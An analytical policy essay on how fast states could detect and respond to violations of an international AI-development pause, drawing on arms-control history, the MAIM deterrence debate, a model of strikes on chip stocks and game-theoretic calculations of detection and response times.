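Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates compared with having no deal, and G is what the cheater gains from finished weapons compared with being caught and punished. The effort costs k, and δ is the weight both states give to the next round. The left side of the condition is what the cheater expects to lose when the deal ends, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes the condition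 easier to meet.

Monitoring must also leave the inspected state safe. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn its layout and weaknesses, and their government may then gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. If ruling out cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in very different negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. In the 1980s, American negotiators first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept the same inspections at home. In the INF treaty, the two sides settled for narrower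 access, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

An exposure agreement would worsen this trade-off because vulnerability is one of its terms. Maps of a data centre's power lines and cooling plant would help a rival respond quickly to a violation, but they would help just as much with an unprovoked attack.

### Iraq in 2003

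The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 largely to end weapons programmes that Iraq had suspended by 1996. American agencies had concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but Coe and Vaynman report that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden such programmes before, so analysts were not surprised to find no direct evidence.

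Many American officials also took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. But Saddam Hussein also had reason to obstruct them for his own safety, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The same office was responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and for his personal security, so inspectors could not examine one without learning about the other.

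People outside the government also believed Iraq had weapons. In 2001, Roberts treated Iraq as one of two cases serious enough to threaten the whole system of arms control, and noted reports that it had resumed its weapons work. He was right that Iraq was defying the Security Council, but that defiance was poor evidence of what it was building.

Debs and Monteiro argue that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators established that it had none after the invasion, at modest cost. The comparison is not quite fair, because those investigators worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. But more time would have helped. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 without finding an active programme, and their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on March 7, 2003 that the remaining work would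 take months.

The United States could have waited for the inspectors in 2003, because sanctions were still keeping Iraq under pressure. Defenders of the war can argue that Saddam planned to restart his weapons programmes, but he planned to do so only after sanctions ended. The invasion came twelve years after the Gulf War and was hardly hasty, but the United States was wrong to stop checking while it still had time. That mistake slowed later responses, including the American one to Syria's reactor, because officials checked their evidence more carefully and allies trusted it less.

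### When a slower response is safer

Extra time before acting is most useful when alarms are often false. Suppose inspectors test 20 compliant sites, and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Requiring a site to fail a second independent test of the same quality before anyone acts cuts that chance to about 5%. The second test takes time and may wrongly clear a real violator, but an agreement that punished a compliant state in most rounds of inspection would not last. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms, though they note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain.

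The economist Thomas Schelling saw the same danger in nuclear forces built to launch on warning. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* reprinted by the blog Isegoria, he wrote that a system able to react within fifteen minutes poses "an awful choice" when the warning is uncertain. Submarines and other forces that can survive an attack depend less on warning, so their commanders can wait. By the same logic, a state can respond more slowly to a suspected violation if it could recover from misjudging it.

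How long a state can wait before acting on a violation depends on the breakout time. If breakout takes 12 months, detection takes three and the counter-measure takes two, leaders have almost seven months to check the evidence and negotiate. If breakout takes six months, they have less than one. Waiting is only worthwhile if it also produces better information. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that existing models predict too many wars because they leave out how states keep revising their estimates of each other's power. But new estimates are of little use if the violator is hardening its sites in the meantime.

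Coe and Vaynman go further and find that a deal can hold even when one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly, provided that monitoring is nearly perfect and reveals nothing of military value. The slow state would then be no worse off under the deal, because its rival could arm just as quickly without one, and both would save the cost of an arms race. This reasoning is less reassuring for a pause in AI development, because the agreement itself would create the leader's delay in restarting.

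## What could a state do about a forbidden AI project, and how fast?

In the older cases, governments acted fastest when they already had a measure they were willing to use. A state could respond to a forbidden AI project by making demands and imposing sanctions, restarting its own research, sabotaging the project with cyberattacks, or physically attacking the data centres. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known proposal for using such measures as a deterrent.

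### The MAIM proposal

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang. They were worried about superintelligence, which IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines as a system "exceeding human capabilities across all strategically important domains." If only one state had such a system, it might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer protected them. Rivals could not rely on promises of peaceful use, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting sabotage, states should be reluctant to start.

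In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe the preferences this argument depends on, using the United States as the leader. China must prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States must prefer slower AI development to war with China. If both countries have these preferences, each holds back. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will see their choices this way.

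States could respond in escalating steps. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises the approach, they would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and keep physical attacks as a last resort. Each step should signal growing alarm and give the rival a chance to stop before the next.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists measures that should keep this ladder stable. States would explain in advance which conduct would provoke which step, and tie their threats to concrete security interests. They would keep discussing their redlines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. They would avoid hardening their AI sites in ways a rival could read as a drastic escalation, and would let each other verify what happens at those sites. A minimal version needs no treaty, but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement and would amount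 to an exposure agreement.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt but not encouraging, because the military response to Iran's 60% enrichment took 50 months, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as temporary, and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably.

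### Four kinds of response

No government has yet used any of these responses against a forbidden AI project. The entries below are rough judgements based on the older cases and, for physical attack, on a computer model of strikes on chips.

| Response | Preparation | Time until it takes effect | How long the effect lasts | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands and sanctions | Days for a demand, months for sanctions with partners | Months to years | As long as the partners hold together | Low, but higher for a blockade |
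| Restarting one's own programme | Little, if chips and staff are ready | Weeks to restart, months to matter | Indefinite, but the rival's project continues | Low for war, high for a race |
| Cyber sabotage | Months or years to gain access | Minutes to months | Probably weeks to months | Moderate to high |
| Physical attack | Months to years | Immediate | About one to five years, for a campaign against dozens of sites | Very high |

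Sanctions are slow mainly because they need partners. The first UN sanctions on Iran came 52 months after exiles disclosed Natanz. For AI, the obvious sanction is to cut off advanced chips or the machines that make them, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block these supply chains for months or years. That would slow the rival's growth but leave it with every chip it had already installed, so a project in its last few months might hardly be affected.

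A state can restart its own programme without access to the rival's territory, and doing so gives the rival little reason to use force. But restarting doesn't end the violation. Russia kept its missiles after the United States left the INF treaty. The response suits a state that was ahead when it stopped, because one that was behind would still be behind, although it might try to steal the leader's model instead. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. Either way, the two countries would be racing again, with less time to make sure they could control what they built.

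Cyber sabotage can damage a training run in minutes or degrade it so slowly that nobody notices for months. But intelligence agencies have to get into the network beforehand, and an attack often reveals the weakness it used, so the same method may not work twice. Within months, Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had wrecked. After a few serious incidents, AI companies would probably isolate their most sensitive computers and screen their staff more carefully. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better, AI-improved surveillance may make covert sabotage less and less feasible. In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI labs as "remarkably lax," so sabotage may work best before anyone has used it.

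Physical attacks take effect at once but need long preparation. Israel attacked Iran seven months after Netanyahu gave the order, and its air force had been training for years. Large AI data centres are much easier to destroy than a plant inside a mountain, but the United States and China can both defend their territory and retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attack might also come when relations were already very bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. A shutdown mechanism installed by agreement could make much of the military preparation unnecessary.

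### How much time would strikes on chips gain?

A model published in 2026 estimates how far attacks on computing capacity would set back the United States or China. It works in four steps:

1. It sets a level of AI that the attacker wants to prevent, expressed as an amount of "effective" computation. If a better algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result, the same chips have twice the effective power.
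2. It projects how many chips each country will have and how they will be spread among data centres. China starts with about 14% of the world's computing power, which falls to 9% by the time of the strike because the model assumes tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. It projects how quickly algorithms will improve, which depends partly on how much computing power researchers have for experiments.
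4. It removes chips, chip factories or both, and calculates how much later the country reaches the chosen level.

| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| The largest data centres, with 50–90% of a country's chips | Short delay |
| Chip factories | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
| Data centres and factories together | Little more peak delay, but the attack stays useful for longer |
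| Both, followed by the destruction of 90% of new chips each month | The longest delay |

The delays range from roughly one to five years across the scenarios, but none exceeds three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

An attack that destroys up to nine-tenths of a country's chips causes only the short delay in the first row because the stock grows so fast. Suppose a country has 100 units now and doubles its stock every year, so that it would have 200 a year from now. If an attack destroys 90 units but the factories keep to schedule, they deliver another 100 over the next twelve months, and the country ends the year with 110, more than it had before the attack. It reaches 200 about six months late. If the attack also destroys the factories, the country stays at 10 units until it can rebuild them or find another supplier.

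A government could also pool the chips that survive an attack. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of them, and of all later chips, to the leading company, which stops serving customers and puts everything into research. Suppose that company held 20 of the country's 100 units of chips and an attack destroyed 70. Nine-tenths of the remaining 30 is 27, so the company would have more chips than before. If the attack destroyed 90 units, the company would have nine, less than half its original number. In the model, pooling nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After an attack on factories alone, it can leave the leading company better off than it would have been without an attack.

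To cause a multi-year delay, the attacker would also have to strike several dozen sites, many with more than one building. The model's author considers this enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more targets to reach and less ability to project force overseas. China also depends on imported chips, so attacking the factories that make them would damage its own supply. An exposure agreement enforced by air strikes would therefore protect China much less than the United States, even if both left their data centres equally open.

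The exact figures are less reliable than the differences between the scenarios, because they depend on forecasts of chip production and software progress and assume that the damaged country keeps building data centres at the planned rate. Private investors and insurers might refuse to back new data centres that could also be attacked, which would lengthen the delay unless the government took over. The model probably also overstates how much pooling would shorten the delay, because it assumes the government pools the chips in the same month as the attack, even though many of them would be in different places and of different designs.

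### Why a late success is worth less

A response can come within the breakout time and still achieve little. If a strike would set a rival back three years in January but only one year in December, deliberating for those eleven months would shorten the setback by two years, even if the bombs destroyed every target.

Israel could wait for construction of the Syrian reactor to advance, because bombing it just before it started destroyed at least as much work as bombing it a year earlier would have. In an AI project, by contrast, much of the progress survives the loss of the building. Researchers remember the better algorithms they have found, and staff can copy a trained model to another site. A later strike on chip factories also achieves less, because the country has already installed more chips. Iran's programme falls between the two, because its plants could be bombed but most of its enriched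 uranium probably survived.

Early strikes would gain the most time, but leaders would have to order them before there was convincing evidence that the project was dangerous. In 2007, President Bush would not bomb a reactor without high confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, even though he had photographs of the inside. A president seems very unlikely to attack dozens of Chinese sites because of a forecast. If leaders waited until a powerful model provided that evidence, strikes would gain less time.

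The time gained might also be less useful. A country that had lost its data centres would probably put its AI work under military control, spread it among hardened sites and look for ways to hit back. Its researchers would have little reason to spend the extra year on safety, and its diplomats would find it harder to accept inspectors. Milder measures are easier to take early, and the model's author thinks they might still deter a rival, though nobody has measured how well they would work.

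### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The war in the Gulf provided some evidence of how data centres withstand attack. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

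It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. AWS said a nearby drone strike damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack was deliberate and meant to reveal how the centre supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, but no outsider has established whether the strikes affected those operations.

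The attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water from firefighting caused more damage (Fortune, 2026). Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region had outages. Kahn notes that data centres depend on exposed cooling and power equipment, so an attack can shut one down without hitting the server halls. The guards and fences at data centres are meant to stop intruders on the ground.

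Repairs have been very slow. On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain sites or one of its UAE sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE sites. AWS divides each region into zones with separate data centres so that one can take over when another fails, but the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what this arrangement could withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). The company was replacing equipment and would give an update "in the coming months" (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

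Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did, by restoring backups or copying their data to AWS sites in other regions. Only those who had kept everything in the worst-hit places lost it for good. This fits the strike model's main finding that a country can lose data centres without losing the work done in them, if it has other chips to use.

But moving a bank's records is much easier than moving a large training run. A developer might keep copies of a half-trained model but have no other group of chips big enough to finish it. AI chips are scarce, so an attack on one of the few largest sites could cause a longer delay than the Gulf cases suggest. AWS's repair times are also hard to apply elsewhere, because it was trying to rebuild in a war zone and could serve its customers from other countries.

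The attacks are weak evidence of whether the United States or China would take the same step. Iran was already under attack and had much less to lose from escalation, and it struck commercial property in two smaller neighbouring countries. About a month later it threatened a $30 billion data centre for the Stargate AI project in the UAE, but did not carry out the strike.

There are already signs that data centres will be hardened against attack. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering underground data centres. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, had suggested missile defences for data centres in the region. Hendrycks and Khoja argued in 2025 that the largest AI sites were too big and produced too much heat to put underground easily. That may still be true, but the attacks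 have given governments a reason to try.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

MAIM depends on rivals believing that a government would use these measures in time. Wildeford and Delaney thought in April 2025 that rivals might not believe this, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September.

Wildeford and Delaney's disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja starts with the threshold for action. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China should act if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They would still permit research in which AI only assists people.

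That is a much better threshold than a vague term such as "human-level AI." Yet a company could approach it gradually by handing over research tasks one at a time, just as Iran raised its enrichment in steps. A clear threshold also doesn't guarantee a quick response, since Iran openly announced its step to 60% and no quick response followed.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But Wildeford and Delaney use the same policy as evidence against MAIM. If China fears a nuclear response to a major cyberattack and doesn't know where the threshold is, it may not dare to sabotage a forbidden American AI project.

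David Abecassis, another critic of the proposal, warned that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt." Past responses make this hard to accept if a recursion takes only months. If it took six months and a rival discovered it after two, the rival would have four months to respond. Israel took six months to bomb an undefended reactor in a much weaker country. A prepared cyberattack might come soon enough, but a campaign that began with sanctions almost certainly would not. Outsiders might also struggle to notice that a recursion had begun.

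Their fallback is to use transparency to enforce earlier redlines, which would leave more time to act. But an earlier redline forbids something less obviously dangerous, so leaders would find it harder to justify an attack when a rival crossed it.

Whether leaders would be willing to act is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Leaders might not recognise the danger with enough confidence to risk a war, especially if their own programme was only slightly behind. They might even prefer risking American domination to risking a nuclear exchange. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once security officials understand what superintelligence could do. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology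 and prepare ways to disrupt it as part of their job.

The last point is persuasive about preparation, since an agency that has spent years inside a rival's network can act within days of receiving an order. But it still needs the order, and better preparation would not have changed Bush's decision in 2007 to respond to Syria with diplomacy.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, is that a state that halts its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead. This is Iklé's problem of restoration in a new form. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still be useful if the rival carries on. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, leaving less for research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking sabotage. This would do more to slow a determined state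 than to deter it.

The United States could also refuse to take part in MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it hardens its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed redlines. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival that hardened its sites and rejected talks would give other states "ample confirmation" of its intentions and so justify stronger measures. But by then those measures might no longer work. Governments had ample confirmation about Fordow in 2009, but the United States did not bomb it until almost 16 years later.

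## Does response time matter more than detection time?

Detection time and response time seem to matter equally unless detection depends on luck and the cheater's gain can become permanent. A government thinking of cheating cares how long it can keep the benefit before its rival takes it away. It has little reason to care whether the rival spends that time looking for the violation or arguing about what to do. When the two delays matter equally, a state should shorten whichever is easier to shorten.

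### A repeated game with a delay

Suppose two states decide every month whether to keep an agreement. Each earns C in a month when both comply. A state that cheats earns T a month, which is more than C, until the rival's counter-measure takes effect. After that, it earns P a month, which is less than C. The counter-measure takes effect after L months, the sum of detection time and response time. Each state values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

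Complying for ever is worth C/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T for the first L months and P after that, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ).

Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when C ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L, which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (T − C) / (T − P).

The right side compares what a cheater gains each month with what it loses when punishment starts. The left side shrinks as L grows, because a later punishment counts for less. Only the total delay appears, so a month of detection time does the same harm as a month of response time.

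With T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and P = 1, the right side is 0.32, and the states need more patience as the delay grows:

| Total delay L | Lowest δ at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.32 |
| 6 months | 0.83 |
| 12 months | 0.91 |
| 24 months | 0.95 |

A state with a δ of 0.9 complies as long as its rival needs less than 11 months in total to detect a violation and respond. If punishment cut the violator's payoff to zero, the limit would rise to just over 14 months. A harsher penalty can make up for a slower one, provided the rival is willing to impose it.

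Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) proved in *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* that cooperation can survive when players learn late what others have done, if the players are patient enough. In their simplest case, news of every move arrives at most K months late, and the players treat the months as K + 1 separate games. If K is 3, January, May and September belong to one game, and February, June and October to the next. In May the players react only to moves made in January and in earlier rounds of the same game, which everyone has seen by then. Each game works as if there were no lag, except that its rounds are four months apart, so the players discount each round by δ^4. The condition above gives the same result with L = 4.

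Fudenberg and colleagues also let some news arrive very late or, with a small probability, never. Cooperation can survive this too, but the proofs need extra conditions. One proof covers two players who see each other's moves almost perfectly when the news arrives, and another covers players who can exchange messages in every round.

These results hold for patient players (δ close to 1), who can tolerate any fixed lag. They fit a long trading relationship better than an AI race, because punishment in the repeated game always arrives and always hurts, however late, but may never come after a successful breakout. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) extends the method to games in which the situation can change before news of a move arrives. But players must eventually see the cheating itself, and according to the paper, the method can hardly work when they have to infer cheating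 from indirect signs.

### Detection by chance

Gan's model of November 2026 includes both a deadline and luck. The deadline is the time the follower needs to catch the halted leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. These run out as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own slower research.

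Each country cares about surviving, which is worth 1, and about controlling what happens afterwards, which is worth another 4. The two share control equally unless one of them completes a breakout. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These inputs give four payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
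|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | C | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never responds | T | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both countries race | R | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

These numbers are totals for one round of the agreement, whereas the repeated game used them as monthly payoffs. R serves as the punishment P, because the wronged country responds by restarting its own programme. Restarting is its better option after a finding, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

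Inspectors find a secret project at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window w, which is the catch-up time minus the implementation delay ℓ, the time the leader needs to restart. The chance that inspectors find nothing in that window is e^(−mw), so cheating is worth

e^(−mw) T + (1 − e^(−mw)) R.

Complying is at least as good when

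m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the leader can restart at once, the window is the full 12 months and inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, they take 31 months on average to find a project that needs 12 months to succeed.

A search this slow can still deter because the time to detection varies. Inspectors who need 31 months on average have a 32% chance of finding a violation in the first 12. A would-be cheater therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of ending up with 1.0 and a two-in-three chance of getting 3.2. On average that is worth 2.5, the same as complying.

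The 32% is (T − C)/(T − R), the same ratio that limited how long a response could take in the repeated game. In Gan's model, it is the lowest probability of timely detection that still deters a violation.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27 times m. Pausing together gives each country 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month, an average of one every 18 months. Inspectors working at that rate deter a breakout only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed for deterrence would reduce each country's payoff by more than pausing adds.

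### The price of a slow response

Each month the leader takes to restart shortens the window and raises the rate of detection it needs. These are the requirements at the start of the pause:

| Time needed to restart | Response window | Findings needed per month | Average time to a finding | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 31 months | Yes |
| 3 months | 9 months | 0.043 | 23 months | Yes |
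| 5 months | 7 months | 0.055 | 18 months | Barely |
| 6 months | 6 months | 0.064 | 16 months | No |
| 9 months | 3 months | 0.128 | 8 months | No |
| 12 months | 0 | No rate is enough | – | No |

A six-month delay doubles the detection rate the countries need, to more than they will pay for. The first month of delay raises the required rate by 9% and the sixth by 17%, and the increases keep growing as the time left to act runs out.

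The longest delay the agreement can tolerate at the start is about 5.1 months. It shrinks along with the catch-up time as both countries install more chips:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Longest tolerable response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 5.1 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.7 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.2 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | None |

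At month 18.9, the catch-up time equals the 6.9-month minimum, and the agreement fails even if the leader can restart instantly. The gap between the two countries' AI systems has stayed the same throughout, so someone watching only that gap would see no warning.

Israel needed 182 days to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007. A restart that took as long would be too slow even on the first day of Gan's pause. But a restart, unlike an air strike, needs no ally's permission and no preparation for war. The leader would still have to check the evidence and decide, which took up much of the time in 2007. Gan omits the time needed for checking by assuming that every finding is true and public. A year into the pause, a government that spent two months confirming a finding would exceed the limit even if its engineers could restart overnight.

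How fast the leader could restart depends on what the agreement lets it keep. If its data centres have been serving customers or doing safety research, the chips are already running and the switch might take weeks. Building a new site would take far longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months. Four months would use up most of the tolerable delay at the start of the pause, and 12 months would equal the whole catch-up time. A cheater without a hidden data centre would face the same construction times, so a ban on new sites could slow both sides.

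Gan's condition also gives an exchange rate between the two delays. Call the breakout time B and the average detection time D. Since D is 1/m, the condition m ≥ ξ/w becomes

ξD + ℓ ≤ B.

This resembles the basic condition that detection time plus response time must be less than breakout time, but detection time has a weight of only 0.38. Response time therefore matters considerably more in this example, since one extra month of it does as much harm as 2.6 extra months of average detection time.

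The weight depends on the temptation to cheat. If an unanswered breakout were worth more than about 5.1 instead of 3.2, ξ would exceed 1, and a month of average detection time would do more harm than a month of response time. A value that high is quite possible if leaders think superintelligence would bring lasting dominance.

The weight given to detection time also depends on what a government wants from monitoring. Inspections that only just deter a breakout would fail to catch 68% of attempts in time. That is enough if the rival calculates as Gan assumes, but a government might worry that the rival is reckless or will misjudge its chances. To catch 90% of attempts in time, inspectors would have to satisfy 2.3D + ℓ ≤ B, which gives detection time six times the weight it has when inspections only just deter. With an instant restart, they would need to find a project in 5.2 months on average,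 and the monitoring would cost over three times what cooperation is worth in the example.

### When better monitoring helps more

Some of Gan's results favour spending on detection. They give the last month of a 36-month pause at which the countries would still find the agreement worth keeping:

| Monitoring cost | Instant restart | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
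| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last almost 13 months longer, while a one-month delay in restarting shortens it by only four. At half the cost and with an instant restart, the agreement effectively lasts for the whole pause. After month 31.8, the remaining pause is shorter than the catch-up time, so the leader restarts on schedule before a breakout can succeed. If the cost doubles, no agreement ever starts, however fast the response.

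But the comparison is uneven, because halving the monitoring cost is a large change and a leader that can already restart instantly has no response time left to save. A fairer test starts with a slow response and compares the two improvements. Halving the monitoring cost lowers the minimum window from 6.9 months to 3.4, while making the restart instant adds the whole response delay back to the window. An instant restart therefore helps more than halving the monitoring cost only when the response takes longer than about three and a half months.

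If the response takes five months, for example, the agreement barely gets started at the baseline cost. Halving the cost would extend it to between months 12 and 13, and an instant restart would extend it to month 18.9. If the response takes two months, the agreement lasts to month 10.9 at the baseline cost. Halving the cost would then extend it to month 25.4, later than the 18.9 from an instant restart.

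Cheaper monitoring can also compensate for a slow government response. At half the baseline cost, even a response as slow as Israel's in 2007 would be fast enough for roughly the first nine months of the pause.

The countries can gain time without shortening either delay if cooperation becomes more valuable. Gan considers an agreement in which both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it along with the pause. The research makes the pause safer, so a breakout is less tempting and the countries will pay more for monitoring. In the example, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

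### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The payoffs are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and he does not try to estimate them. The monitoring cost of 27 is also illustrative, because nobody has yet priced a system that could find secret AI projects at a known rate. The dates are therefore a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the effects is more reliable, because a slower response always leaves a shorter window, and growing computing power always shortens the catch-up time as long as the other inputs stay the same.

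Small changes can move the dates a long way:

| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| The leader expects 60% | 2.9 |
| A full-speed path to the top AI milestone takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The agreement is less stable when the leader expects to do well in a race, because the follower then gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat.

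Closer rivals also have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than the 6.9-month minimum, so the agreement never starts at the baseline cost. At half that cost it could start, but the leader would have less than one month to respond. If the countries are also equal in capability, a cheater moves ahead on its first day, and the agreement can work only if a short lead is not enough to win. If a breakout takes 12 months of full-speed progress to become decisive, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, the agreement never starts.

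Gan also assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the leader's frozen position. In his calibration, the leader could wait the full 36 months and still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6. So a breakout is worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. If it is not, both delays matter much less than they appear to in the tables.

A leader that detects a violation may still be unwilling to respond. The 10%, 20% and 40% catastrophe risks are lower than those in the AI development scenario that Gan uses for the rest of the model. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk, and 36 months of cooperation carry a 2.3% risk. The leader would rather let the follower advance than restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to race becomes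 believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and by month 10.4 the catch-up time is too short. In a less dangerous version, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails within days at the baseline cost.

A government in the first situation could have its engineers and chips ready and still have no usable response. Critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) raised the same doubt about attacks on data centres, a much harsher measure.

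### Would anyone see the violation?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that detection is the weak point of MAIM. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks rivals will watch chips, computing power and data centres, which may reveal little about how close a project is to superintelligence. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

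The DeepSeek example shows that a rival can gain ground without the large chip purchases that outsiders watch for. It does not show what an exposure agreement would miss, because DeepSeek was not hiding from a treaty and no inspectors were looking at its data centres. Outsiders can also overestimate a threat. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare sabotage, when China only wants to expand its cloud services.

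He adds that work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow, and that each side may use the spying needed for deterrence to steal the other's research. Finally, he says AI may advance in sudden spurts, leaving no time between the first sign of a breakthrough and its use. This argument about detection applies at least as strongly to response. If a breakout took three weeks, detecting it on the first day would not help a government that needed months to decide.

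Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about declared sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, and included rapid progress in algorithms and training runs spread over many small sites. They rated an arrangement for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as only "maybe" verifiable after five years of effort.

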